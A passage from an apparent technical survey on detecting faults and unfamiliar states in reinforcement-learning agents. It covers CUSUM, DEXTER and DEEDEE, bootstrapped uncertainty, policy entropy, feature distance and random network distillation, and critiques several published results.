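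In 1971, Gary Lorden formalised the question of whether another detector could be faster than CUSUM. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey, explains that he measured the average delay for the least favourable onset and the least favourable history before it. He proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay in the limit where false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the result is exact for any permitted false-alarm rate. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) notes that his result requires an alarm threshold that produces exactly that rate.

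The two-state chain illustrates this condition. At a height of $\ln 1000$, an alarm takes four jumps of 2.2. An exact calculation gives a mean of 9,220 steps to a false alarm and an average delay of 4.8 steps when the total starts at zero. At a height of 6.5, three jumps are enough. The mean time to a false alarm falls to 1,020 steps, still within the limit, and the average delay falls to 3.6 steps.

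Both proofs assume that observations are independent and identically distributed before the change and again after it, and that we know both distributions (*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, 2009). The states of the two-state chain are correlated, but its switches and stays are independent, so the theorem applies. Most environments lack this independence. For dependent data, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes a generalised CUSUM that uses the probability of each observation given the past. Transition probabilities already have this form, and under further conditions the procedure is again optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

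### When the changed dynamics are unknown

Nobody has a model of every future fault, and a CUSUM designed for the wrong one can be very slow. Suppose we design it for a fall in the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.1, but the probability falls only to 0.8. Most steps still lower the total, and the alarm takes about 560 steps on average, compared with 155 for a CUSUM designed for the fall to 0.8. The opposite mistake adds much less delay. A CUSUM designed for the fall to 0.8 detects a fall to 0.1 in about 11 steps instead of 4. If we have to guess, it is safer to design for the smallest change that matters.

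A generalised likelihood ratio avoids committing to one guess. For every possible onset, the detector finds the dynamics that best explain the transitions since then. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this statistic for decision processes. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the evidence that transition $i$ provides for some changed dynamics $\theta$, computed like $L_t$ above. The statistic at step $t$ is then

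$$\max_{j \le m}\;\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=t-j}^{t} L_i(\theta)$$

The search covers only dynamics that differ from the normal ones by at least a chosen minimum, and $m$ limits how far back it goes. If ten of the last 20 transitions in the two-state chain were switches, the best fit is a switching probability of 0.5, and the evidence for it is about 10.2 nats. But the search also fits chance patterns in normal data, so it needs an alarm height above $\ln 1000$ to keep the same false-alarm rate.

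The window $m$ keeps the computation manageable but also limits how much evidence can accumulate. Over a window of 50 steps, the change to 0.8 provides only about 2.2 nats on average, far below any reasonable alarm threshold.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies CUSUM to learned dynamics models. The agent keeps learning and builds a library of contexts, each with its own policy and ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the reward. The detector keeps a running total for each stored context that compares how well that context and the current one predict each transition. When a total exceeds the alarm height, the agent switches to that context's policy. Because the models also predict the reward, the method can detect a new goal even when the physics hasn't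 changed.

A further total signals a context that isn't in the library. There is no model to compare with, so the detector uses a stand-in whose prediction is always wrong by $\delta$ standard deviations. For a single reading, the evidence then simplifies to

$$L_t = \frac{z_t^2 - \delta^2}{2}$$

where $z_t$ is the current model's error in standard deviations. With $\delta = 2$, an error of three standard deviations adds 2.5 and an error of one subtracts 1.5. This is a running total of squared prediction errors, minus an allowance for normal ones.

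Alegre and colleagues set the alarm threshold to 100, which nominally means about one false alarm in $10^{43}$ steps. That figure assumes perfect models, and the proof doesn't cover a stand-in that changes with every observation. A newly created model is also unreliable, so they wait until the predictions of the networks in its ensemble mostly agree before computing totals. They argue that a waiting period like this is unavoidable, because no method can keep up with contexts that change arbitrarily fast.

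On the simulated half-cheetah, joint faults and new target speeds pushed the totals above the alarm threshold within a few steps. When familiar contexts alternated every 25 steps, the agent earned almost as much reward as one that knew each change in advance. The changes must have been large, because reaching 100 nats in five steps takes 20 nats per step. The change from 0.9 to 0.8 in the two-state chain would need about 2,250 steps to reach the same total. The method never distinguished an opposing wind from normal conditions, but the agent lost little reward because the same policy worked in both.

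### Correlated scores

Most of the anomaly scores described so far are distances or prediction errors, not likelihood ratios, and consecutive scores are often correlated. A CUSUM can still add them up, but the formulas for false alarms no longer apply. With the correlation of 0.95 from the earlier example, the variance of a long sum is 39 times what it would be if the scores were independent, so the total drifts much further by chance.

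Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem using the rewards of a fixed policy. On the half-cheetah, they found that rewards stay correlated for hundreds of steps, and that the variance and correlations depend on the time within the episode. They therefore treat each episode as one long vector of rewards, independent of the other episodes, and estimate the vector's mean and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from recorded normal episodes.

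If every expected reward falls by the same amount and the rewards are Gaussian, the best test is a threshold on the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

where $X$ is the vector of rewards. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards, with variances of 1 and 9. An ordinary sum has a variance of 10, and a fall of $\epsilon$ in both rewards shifts it by $2\epsilon$, or 0.63$\epsilon$ standard deviations. Weighting each reward by the inverse of its variance gives a shift of 1.05$\epsilon$ standard deviations, because the noisy reward no longer hides the fall in the steady one. With correlated rewards, the matrix also corrects for readings that largely repeat each other. The sum can stop partway through an episode, so an alarm doesn't have to wait for the end.

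For falls that affect only part of an episode, Greenberg and Mannor use a variant that applies the same correction for correlation and then sums only the lowest values.

To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw whole episodes at random from the normal recordings and compute the statistic on them. This preserves the correlations within each episode and gives a false-alarm rate for a given number of episodes without assuming that steps are independent. The method needs a lot of data. They used up to 10,000 reference episodes and report that 300 gave reasonable results on the half-cheetah, which is still several times the 50 or so that many detectors for agents use. In tests on Pendulum, the half-cheetah and a simulated humanoid, they report that their method detected changes faster and more often than three alternative tests, in some cases by orders of magnitude.

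The test works for any signal with repeated episodes, so when no reward is available, an engineer could apply it to an anomaly score and look for a rise in the score rather than a fall.

### When the policy hides the evidence

The policy cancels out of the likelihood ratio, but it still determines which transitions occur and therefore how much evidence they contain. If the lander never fires its dead left engine, every $L_t$ is zero and the delay is infinite.

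Banerjee and colleagues examine this trade-off in a warehouse whose manager orders stock before knowing the demand. At some point, the distribution of demand changes from Poisson with a mean of 2 to uniform. The manager sees only the remaining stock. If the shelf holds 3 units, demands of 5 and 15 both leave zero, so the manager can't tell them apart. Keeping more stock would reveal more about the change but cost more.

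They propose a two-threshold strategy. The agent follows its normal policy while the evidence for a change is below the lower threshold. Between the thresholds, it takes the actions expected to be most informative, returning to its normal policy if the evidence drops back below the lower one. Above the upper threshold, it adopts the best policy for the changed conditions. In their simulations, they track the evidence with the Shiryaev statistic, which sums over possible onsets of the change, weighted by their prior probability, whereas CUSUM uses only the most likely onset.

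For a warehouse with room for 20 units and a penalty of 100 for each lost sale, the normal policy gave 2.56 nats of evidence per step, while the most informative actions gave 8.45. The average cost was 4,980 with one threshold and 4,579 with two. A manager who knew when the change happened would have paid 4,057, so the second threshold removed more than 40% of the avoidable cost. The second threshold helped less in a warehouse with room for only 10 units, where the normal policy was already almost as informative as the best actions.

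These results assume that the manager knows both demand distributions in advance. The paper only proposes an extension to unknown changes, based on generalised likelihood ratios. Informative actions are also much less risky in a warehouse than in flight. Still, probing only when there is some evidence of a fault is safer than probing all the time.

### Time-series features and DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues designed their detector, DEXTER, for persistent faults, such as noise that becomes correlated when the fault begins. They test the 1-step correlation described earlier, where each noise value depends on the one before, and a 2-step version, where each value depends on the one two steps earlier. The 2-step noise therefore consists of two interleaved sequences.

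In ARTS, the simplest environment, the agent observes only one noisy signal. ARNO adds noise to the observations of CartPole, Acrobot or Reacher, and ARNS adds it to the state before each transition, which alters the dynamics. In ARNO and ARNS, the policies train with uncorrelated noise at three strengths, which reduce their reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%.

These tests may be easier than they appear. Nasvytis and colleagues say that the noise keeps its magnitude and changes only its correlation. That would require shrinking the random term $\varepsilon_t$ at onset, but their published formula includes no such correction. If the term keeps its size, the noise also becomes much stronger, and a detector could succeed by detecting the increase alone.

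DEXTER takes the last ten values of each reading separately and computes 794 features from them, including the median, the number of peaks, correlations at different lags and properties of the frequency spectrum. An isolation forest then scores these features. Each tree repeatedly splits normal training examples at random values of randomly chosen features until the examples are separate. An unusual example tends to be alone after only a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high anomaly score. DEXTER averages the scores over all readings, which could dilute the high score from a fault in a single sensor.

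In ARTS, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for 1-step and 0.83 for 2-step correlation, while PEDM was at chance. DEXTER had the highest AUROC of the four detectors tested in 17 of 18 ARNO settings and 11 of 12 ARNS settings. PEDM succeeded only with 1-step noise on Reacher's observations, where its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.87.

The two other detectors were high-dimensional change-point methods from statistics, built mainly to find shifts in the mean of Gaussian data. On Reacher, their AUROCs were only 0.51 to 0.53 because they almost always raised an alarm within the first few steps. The arm's average position changes as it moves, even when nothing is wrong, so these methods can't work on raw readings without a model of normal movement.

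A second version, DEXTER+C, feeds the scores into a CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar{A})$$

$A_t$ is DEXTER's score and $\bar{A}$ is its average on clean data. The threshold is based on the highest total reached in each full clean episode, with a target of false alarms in 1% of episodes. Under ARNO noise on CartPole, DEXTER+C took an average of 13 to 23 steps to detect a fault, compared with 79 to 199 for a CUSUM version of PEDM. It was much slower on Reacher with 2-step noise, at 72 to 197 steps. These averages count a missed fault as a full episode, about 200 steps.

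One problem with this CUSUM is that it subtracts only the mean score. A log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before a fault, which keeps pulling the total back to zero. A score with only its mean subtracted averages zero before a fault, so nothing pulls the total back, and chance alone will trigger an alarm in a long enough episode. The usual remedy is to subtract slightly more than the mean.

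The other problem is that the published pseudocode resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative during operation, but not during calibration. Suppose clean scores are 0.1 below average for 100 steps and then 0.1 above average for 100 steps. During calibration, the total falls to −10 and returns to zero, so its peak is zero. During operation, it stays at zero for the first 100 steps and then climbs to 10. A threshold based on the calibration peaks would therefore flag every one of these clean episodes. The code that produced the results may differ from the pseudocode.

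DEXTER+C's detection delays on the altered-physics benchmark by Haider and colleagues raise concerns about false alarms. It took 42 to 54 steps on each of the ten minor disturbances and 50 to 56 on six of the ten severe ones. True detections should come much sooner when the change is much larger. We would expect delays to depend so little on the fault if many alarms had nothing to do with it, but the tables include no measured false-alarm rate to confirm this. In a 2026 retest, DEXTER's CUSUM variant was also slower than plain DEXTER.

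PEDM's results show that accumulation can also hurt detection when the score is good. On CartPole, its CUSUM version detected four of the five severe disturbances within two steps on average and the other within three. On Reacher, three severe disturbances had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.98 but average delays of 192 to 201 steps, so the alarm almost never came. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so a few huge errors in clean episodes would barely affect it. But those errors would add their full size to the running total, which could push the threshold too high for disturbed episodes to reach. Capping the scores before adding them up might help.

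### Are two features enough?

DEXTER computes 794 features from ten numbers, so most of them must be redundant. Aljaafari and colleagues keep the ten-step windows and the isolation forests in DEEDEE but use only two features. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

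The similarity is close to $s$ when the reading hardly changes and close to zero when it changes a lot. The average is meant to capture shifts in the overall level, and the similarity to capture changes in short-term behaviour. Unlike DEXTER, DEEDEE requires tuning. Aljaafari and colleagues set $s$ to 1.5 and chose $\sigma$ on a separate set of 100 episodes.

The table gives average AUROCs, calculated from the individual results in the two papers. Each noise average covers 12 settings on CartPole and Reacher, and each Reacher average covers five disturbances.

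| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations (ARNO) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the dynamics (ARNS) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Reacher, minor disturbances | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Reacher, severe disturbances | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

DEEDEE's advantage over DEXTER on correlated noise comes mostly from Reacher. DEEDEE's results were usually worse and less consistent when it used only one of its two features. PEDM is clearly better than both methods at detecting severe changes in physics, so two simple features can't replace a dynamics model.

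Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation. Averaging over the window probably explains much of it. Independent errors largely cancel over ten steps, so their average has a tenth of the variance of a single error. Errors with a 1-step correlation of 0.95 mostly have the same sign, so their average keeps about 85% of that variance, even if the individual errors are no larger. With 2-step noise, the average keeps about 46%. This fits the ARNO results, where DEEDEE did worse on 2-step than on 1-step noise in all six comparisons.

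Training on 45 episodes of 100 steps from Pusher took about 2 seconds for DEEDEE, 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. These times don't include scoring, which a deployed agent needs at every step, but DEEDEE's two features should also take far less time to compute then than DEXTER's 794.

The accuracy figures for altered physics are less trustworthy. DEEDEE's AUROC is exactly the same for the minor version of a disturbance (a 1% change) as for the severe one in four of the five disturbances on Reacher and three of the five on Pusher. This is unlikely if the score responds to the fault, but it could happen if the score responds to normal movement within the episode. The paper also lists AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.88 for DEXTER on changes in Reacher's body mass, where Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. The higher figures are identical to DEXTER's results for Pusher, which suggests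 a copying error.

Aljaafari and colleagues mention a CUSUM version of DEEDEE, called DEEDEE+C, but publish no results for it. They also report no detection delays for DEEDEE itself, so it is unclear how soon DEEDEE would raise an alarm at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

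## Can the agent's own networks signal that a state is new?

Dynamics models and time-series detectors are extra software to build, train and run. The agent already contains a network trained on the same experience, and that network may respond differently to an unfamiliar state even though it still outputs an ordinary action. A detector could measure how much several estimates of an action's value differ, how evenly the policy spreads probability over actions, or how far a hidden layer's activations lie from those recorded in training.

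Comparing value estimates requires a network that produces several of them, so the developer has to plan for this before training. Computing the entropy of the action probabilities requires a policy that outputs probabilities, which the lander's value-based policy does not. Every network has activations, and a developer can record them after training without changing the network.

### When value estimates disagree

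For each action $a$ in state $s$, the lander's network outputs $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Nothing in training makes this number look odd in a strange state. Many value networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so the function they compute is made of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. If the estimate for firing the left engine rises from 100 at a tilt of 10 degrees to 130 at 20 degrees, it may well reach 280 at 70 degrees, which is more than a typical good landing earns. During training, the agent would probably have tried the action, crashed and corrected the estimate, but the network stops learning after training, so the error remains.

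A detector can score a state by the variance of several separate estimates of the chosen action's value, just as ensemble disagreement measures the spread of predictions.

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to estimate a network's uncertainty. Dropout runs one network ten times and switches off random units each time. Bootstrapping gives the network ten output layers, called heads, on top of shared hidden layers. Each head trains on its own random fifth of the data.

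The test environment was a board of 12 by 4 squares with a wall between its two halves. The agent started in the left half and had to reach a goal in the right half, earning 100 points for arriving and losing one for every other step. The researchers then swapped the two halves to make a mirrored board, and measured the average uncertainty on both boards at many points over 10,000 training episodes.

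With bootstrapping, uncertainty on the ordinary board fell during training, and uncertainty on the mirrored board was higher throughout. With dropout, uncertainty was often higher on the mirrored board early in training, but later it was higher on the ordinary board. A developer who tested the dropout detector early in training and deployed the agent after further training could have ended up with a detector that flagged familiar states more readily than new ones.

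Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an explanation by Osband and colleagues, which is that the randomness of ordinary dropout does not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a hidden unit adds $v$ to the value estimate and stays on with probability 0.95, the setting in this experiment. Switching it on and off then contributes a variance of

$$0.95 \times 0.05 \times v^2 \approx 0.05\,v^2$$

This expression depends on the size of the estimate but not on the amount of data, so the spread can grow as the agent learns to expect 100 points. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a version of dropout that learns its own switching rates was also unreliable.

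The gap between the boards grew when the researchers added the output of a fixed, untrained random network, called a prior, to the output of the heads. The heads all learn to compensate for the prior where there are data, but nothing makes them compensate in the same way elsewhere, so their estimates differ more there.

These results are averages over many states, so they don't show how often a detector would misjudge a single one. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) therefore flagged a state as new when its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average. If the uncertainties were normally distributed, this threshold would wrongly flag about 16% of ordinary steps, or roughly 80 in a 500-step episode.

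On a similar board, the start and goal were moved step by step away from their training positions. Bootstrapping's F1 scores ranged from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for a strong one, while dropout's ranged from 0.020 to 0.738. On a version of the lander with a movable pad, the best bootstrapping score was 0.903, and dropout scored between 0.280 and 0.484.

Bootstrapping is clearly better here, but on a test with equal numbers of ordinary and altered samples, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. By that standard, a score of 0.674 is no better than flagging everything. The test may be at fault, though, because the mildest change moved the start and goal ranges by only one column each. Most episodes still had positions that could have occurred in training, yet every sample counted as new.

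A different weakness of the lander test is that a range check on a single number would have perfectly detected its most altered version. The researchers added the pad's coordinates to the state, and in that version the pad was always further to the right than in any training episode. The test also illustrates an advantage of the agent's own networks over dynamics models. Moving the pad doesn't change the physics, so a dynamics model's prediction error may not rise, but the value of each action depends on where the pad is.

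With bootstrapping, average uncertainty rose across the altered environments as the agent's total reward fell. With dropout, uncertainty dropped sharply between two versions of the board even though the reward also fell. A detector that tracks the reward would be valuable, but these figures compare whole environments, so they don't show whether high uncertainty predicts which individual landing will fail.

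### Why entropy falls in unfamiliar states too

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, propose using the entropy of a policy's action probabilities to detect new states. They reason that training makes the best action in each familiar state more and more likely, so the entropy falls in those states and stays high elsewhere. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. If one action has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 0.17 nats.

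They tested this on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A generator produces the levels, so the researchers could train each agent on four levels and treat states from newly generated levels as new. They trained 40 agents for 2.5 million steps each and kept the eight that learned to reach the maximum score.

| Detector | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the policy after its first update | 0.74 |
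| Entropy of the final policy | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| Two adversarially trained detectors | 0.69 and 0.65 |

The final policy's entropy was the weakest score in the table, and its AUROC varied widely across the eight agents, from 0.52 to 0.76. The best score came from a copy of the policy saved after the first of 150 updates. This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the method, since a policy that has barely been trained can't yet have developed low entropy in familiar states. It also makes the method much less practical, because a developer would have to keep this early copy and run it alongside the final policy.

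One likely reason the final policy does worse is that a network uses the same weights in every state, so training that makes it decisive in familiar states tends to make it decisive in others too. Linear extrapolation can strengthen this effect. With two actions, a policy typically computes a score for each and gives the better one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap between the scores. Suppose the gap is 1 at a tilt of 20 degrees and grows by 0.1 per degree. At 70 degrees, where the policy has no experience, the gap is 6, so the probability of the preferred action rises from 0.73 to 0.998 and the entropy falls from 0.58 nats to 0.02.

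Entropy also depends on choices unrelated to novelty. Many training algorithms, including the one used on CoinRun, can add a bonus for high entropy to encourage exploration, and a larger bonus makes the policy more random even in familiar states.

Another reason, Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest, is that the network computes general features of the image early in training, and later training narrows these to the ones that matter for the reward. They did not test this idea, but it raises the question of what the hidden layers retain.

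### Distance between features

The activations of the last hidden layer, written $f(s)$ and usually called features, contain much more information than a single entropy value. The method by Zhang and colleagues, which groups training states by the policy's chosen action, uses these features. If $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ are their mean and covariance for action $a$, the score of a new state is its Mahalanobis distance to the closest group:

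$$D(s) = \min_a \; \left(f(s)-\mu_a\right)^{\top}\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,\left(f(s)-\mu_a\right)$$

In an invented example with two uncorrelated features, the first has a variance of 4 in training and largely determines the action, while the second has a variance of 0.01 and hardly affects it. Using the covariance here means dividing each squared shift by the feature's variance. A new state that shifts the first feature by 1 therefore scores $1^2/4 = 0.25$, while one that shifts the second by only 0.5 scores $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$. The distance can be large even when the policy's action stays the same.

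A few corrupted training states can spoil this score by inflating the covariance. Suppose a feature has the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 in training, and the 9.0 comes from a sensor glitch. The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation 3.2, so a new value of 5 lies less than one standard deviation from the mean and looks normal. The robust variant by Zhang and colleagues estimates the mean and covariance from only the most tightly clustered part of the data. In this example, the first four values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the new value lies more than 50 standard deviations from the mean.

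Robust estimation can mistake rare moments in an agent's normal behaviour for outliers. The lander touches down for only a few steps per episode, so its features at touchdown may look like outliers among the hundreds of steps in the air. An estimator that discards them will then raise an alarm at every good landing. Grouping by action helps only if the policy acts differently at those rare moments.

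The method also needs a lot of data. A layer of 64 units has a covariance matrix with 2,080 distinct entries, and a layer of 512 units has one with 131,328. The developer has to estimate a matrix like this from correlated states for every action, including actions the policy rarely chooses.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on Atari games with random, adversarial and out-of-distribution states, and reported that it was effective. The final version of *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from 2024, adds classical control tasks, driving scenarios and a conformal variant that doesn't assume the features are Gaussian. This variant is sensible because units that output zero for every negative input rarely produce a Gaussian distribution. But correlated states undermine its guarantee, as they do for other conformal thresholds.

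### Does training discard the evidence?

If two states produce exactly the same features, every quantity computed from those features is the same for both, so no threshold or distance formula can separate them. This limit applies to entropy, feature distance and bootstrapped heads that share their hidden layers. It matters because training rewards a network only for distinctions that help it act well or predict values, so the features may leave out what makes a state new.

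Suppose the lander had a ninth reading, fuel temperature, which varied during training but never affected the outcome. A well-trained network may learn to give it almost no weight. If the fuel then overheats dangerously, the network's features barely change and no alarm sounds. A crude detector that reads the temperature directly would flag the change immediately.

The same property is an advantage when the change is harmless. If someone repaints the background of a video game, a detector that works on raw images may raise an alarm in every frame. A network that has learned to ignore the background will produce nearly the same features and choose the same actions, so there may be nothing to warn about. But the overheating fuel and the repainted background both leave the features almost unchanged, so we need knowledge from outside the network to tell which one matters.

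How much a trained network discards is less clear. If the fuel temperature is always recorded as zero in training, the weights attached to it receive no gradient and keep their random starting values, unless the training method shrinks unused weights. A nonzero reading will then disturb the features. So a network may react strongly to an input that never varied in training, and ignore one that varied but was irrelevant to the task. The second case is more dangerous, because training pushes the network to suppress such inputs.

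*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) found that Mahalanobis distance works well with image classifiers because it uses information that is not useful for classification. This fits the example of the feature with a variance of 0.01, where a small change in something the network barely uses produces a large distance. It also suggests that networks keep some information they don't need for their task, so feature distance should suffer less from discarded information than entropy, which depends only on the final action probabilities. But feature distance may also respond to harmless changes for the same reason, so it can't fully combine sensitivity to this extra information with insensitivity to harmless changes.

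In CoinRun, by contrast, detection was better before training had shaped the features. This is only weak evidence that training discards information, because a general fall in entropy would produce the same pattern. Measuring feature distances at several points in training would help to distinguish the two explanations. The benefit of random priors is also consistent with training discarding information, because an untrained network has not learned to ignore any part of the state and so can react to changes that the trained layers suppress.

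Few tests from 2025 or 2026 appear able to settle this question for policies trained by reinforcement learning. None of the fifteen detectors that Mittag and colleagues compared in 2026 uses the policy's own network. The detectors by Aljaafari and colleagues and by Prashant and colleagues don't either, although Prashant and colleagues included value uncertainty as a baseline in their test on rare states. The 2025 navigation study InFeR supports detectors built into the policy, but it concerns robots that steer by camera. Detectors for large robot models also use internal features, but the models usually learn these features by imitating demonstrations rather than by maximising reward.

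The older results on entropy and feature distance have therefore not been checked with the matched-time comparisons that lowered other detectors' scores. Such a comparison would be fairly easy to run, because Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench to accept new detectors, and computing a feature distance requires only the trained policy and its clean episodes.

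## Can novelty bonuses from exploration serve as alarms after training?

Some agents train alongside an extra network used only to measure novelty. An agent can learn by trial and error only if it sometimes finds a reward, and in some tasks it almost never does. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps. Researchers therefore often add an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The agent then learns from the sum $e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ is the game's own reward at step $t$ and $i_t$ is the bonus.

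An exploration bonus, like an anomaly score, should be high in new states and low in familiar ones. A developer could keep the bonus network after training, freeze it, and raise an alarm whenever its output exceeds a threshold.

### Counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest bonus depends on $n(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, for instance $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. This works on a small board, but the lander's position and speed are continuous, so almost no state occurs twice and nearly every count would be zero.

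Pseudo-counts, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, solve this with a model that estimates how probable each state is. Suppose the model gives a state a probability of $\rho$, and $\rho'$ after training on that state once more. If the model were simply counting, and the state made up $N$ of $n$ visits, the two numbers would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

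A rise from 0.0200 to 0.0297, for example, gives a pseudo-count of 2. A state that has never occurred can still have a positive pseudo-count if similar states have.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that count-based methods are complicated to compute and that pseudo-counts can have a large variance. Pseudo-counts are also inconvenient as alarms because the model must train on each new state to obtain $\rho'$ and then discard the update.

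### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues proposed a simpler bonus, random network distillation (RND). It uses two networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into a list of meaningless but fixed numbers. The second, the predictor, trains on the states the agent visits and learns to output the same numbers as the target. The bonus is the squared gap between them:

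$$h(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s;\theta) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the target, $\hat{f}$ is the predictor and $\theta$ stands for the predictor's weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target outputs (0.80, −0.30) when the lander is upright. The predictor has trained on thousands of similar states and outputs (0.79, −0.31), so the score is 0.0002. At a tilt of 70 degrees, the target outputs (−0.5, 1.2). The predictor has never trained on states like this and outputs (0.4, 0.6), so the score is 1.17.

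Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant, and then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit increased.

Like other detectors that score single states, RND can miss the overpowered engine. But its two networks could take more than the state as input. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) gives them state-action pairs from an expert's recordings, and uses the gap between their outputs to judge whether a pair belongs to the expert's behaviour. Adding the next state as a third input would in principle let RND detect abnormal transitions too.

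### Four bonuses in front of a television

Suppose the agent can see a television showing static. The next frame is unpredictable, but the static shouldn't set off an alarm if the television was there during training.

A curiosity bonus is the error of a model that predicts the next observation. Static on a television stays unpredictable, so the agent may keep watching it instead of exploring. Burda and colleagues saw a similar failure in Montezuma's Revenge when they changed only the prediction task in random network distillation (RND), so that the model predicted features of the next observation from the current observation and action. The average final score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent into the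 other room. If this bonus were frozen after training and used as an alarm, it would go off at a doorway the agent had crossed thousands of times. Raising the threshold would stop these alarms but could hide real faults elsewhere.

Pseudo-counts depend on the density model. Suppose a frame has 1,000 pixels, each black or white, and the model treats them as independent. After 100,000 frames of static, the formula above gives a new frame a pseudo-count of about 100. A count of exact matches would still be zero, so the density model helps, but the static becomes familiar very slowly.

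Disagreement bonuses reward an agent according to how much the predictions of several models differ. If the models minimise squared error, the best prediction for each pixel of static is a medium grey. With enough data, all the models should predict this grey, so the bonus disappears. Once the models are frozen, the bonus is the same ensemble score that fails to detect the overpowered engine.

RND avoids the randomness of the next frame because the target's output depends only on the current frame. This solves the doorway problem completely, since both rooms are familiar and it doesn't matter which one comes next. Static is harder because every frame is a new input. The predictor has to learn how the target responds to static in general, and its error may stay higher than for a blank wall.

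Some other bonuses reward how much a prediction model improves after seeing a new observation. They also don't reward static, since there is nothing to learn from it, but Burda and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding to use at scale. They are also hard to use as alarms, because a frozen model doesn't improve.

### What has to change after training

For the bonus to work as an alarm after training, its predictor has to stop learning. During training, the bonus is supposed to fade as the agent returns to a state. If the predictor kept learning after deployment, a lasting fault would come to look normal in the same way. If each step of a fault reduced the predictor's error by 1%, the score would fall to about 3% of its initial value over the 334 steps that OOD-RL-Bench allows after a fault begins.

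Updates to the normalisation statistics also have to stop after training. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each reading and divide by a running standard deviation, because the target network's weights can't adapt to the scale of the data. If these statistics keep updating, a constant sensor error of 20 degrees will gradually shift the mean until the network's input returns to normal. They also clip each normalised reading at 5 standard deviations. If the lander's tilt has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees, tilts of 25 and 70 degrees become the same input. Clipping at this level is sensible for an exploration bonus, but an alarm probably needs a wider range.

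Freezing everything doesn't fix a deeper mismatch between the bonus network, which learned from all of training, and the finished policy, which mainly reflects the later part. The table shows an invented training history for the lander, with a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

| State | Early visits | Late visits | Bonus, all visits | Bonus, late visits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 2,000 | 38,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
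| Touchdown on one leg | 20 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Tilt of 70 degrees | 400 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The untrained lander tumbled and often tilted to 70 degrees. The trained policy never tilts that far, but it sometimes touches down on one leg. A count over all visits makes the tilt look more familiar than the one-legged touchdown, so any threshold that tolerates the touchdown also lets the tilt pass. The tilt stands out clearly if only visits from late in training are counted.

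The policy may also have forgotten what it learned from those early tumbles. The lander policy in OOD-RL-Bench trained for 210,000 steps, drawing examples from a replay buffer of the latest 100,000 transitions. A tumble at step 5,000 had therefore left the buffer by about step 105,000, and the network kept changing for another 105,000 steps without it. An RND predictor can also forget early states as its weights change, but it may not forget the same ones as the policy.

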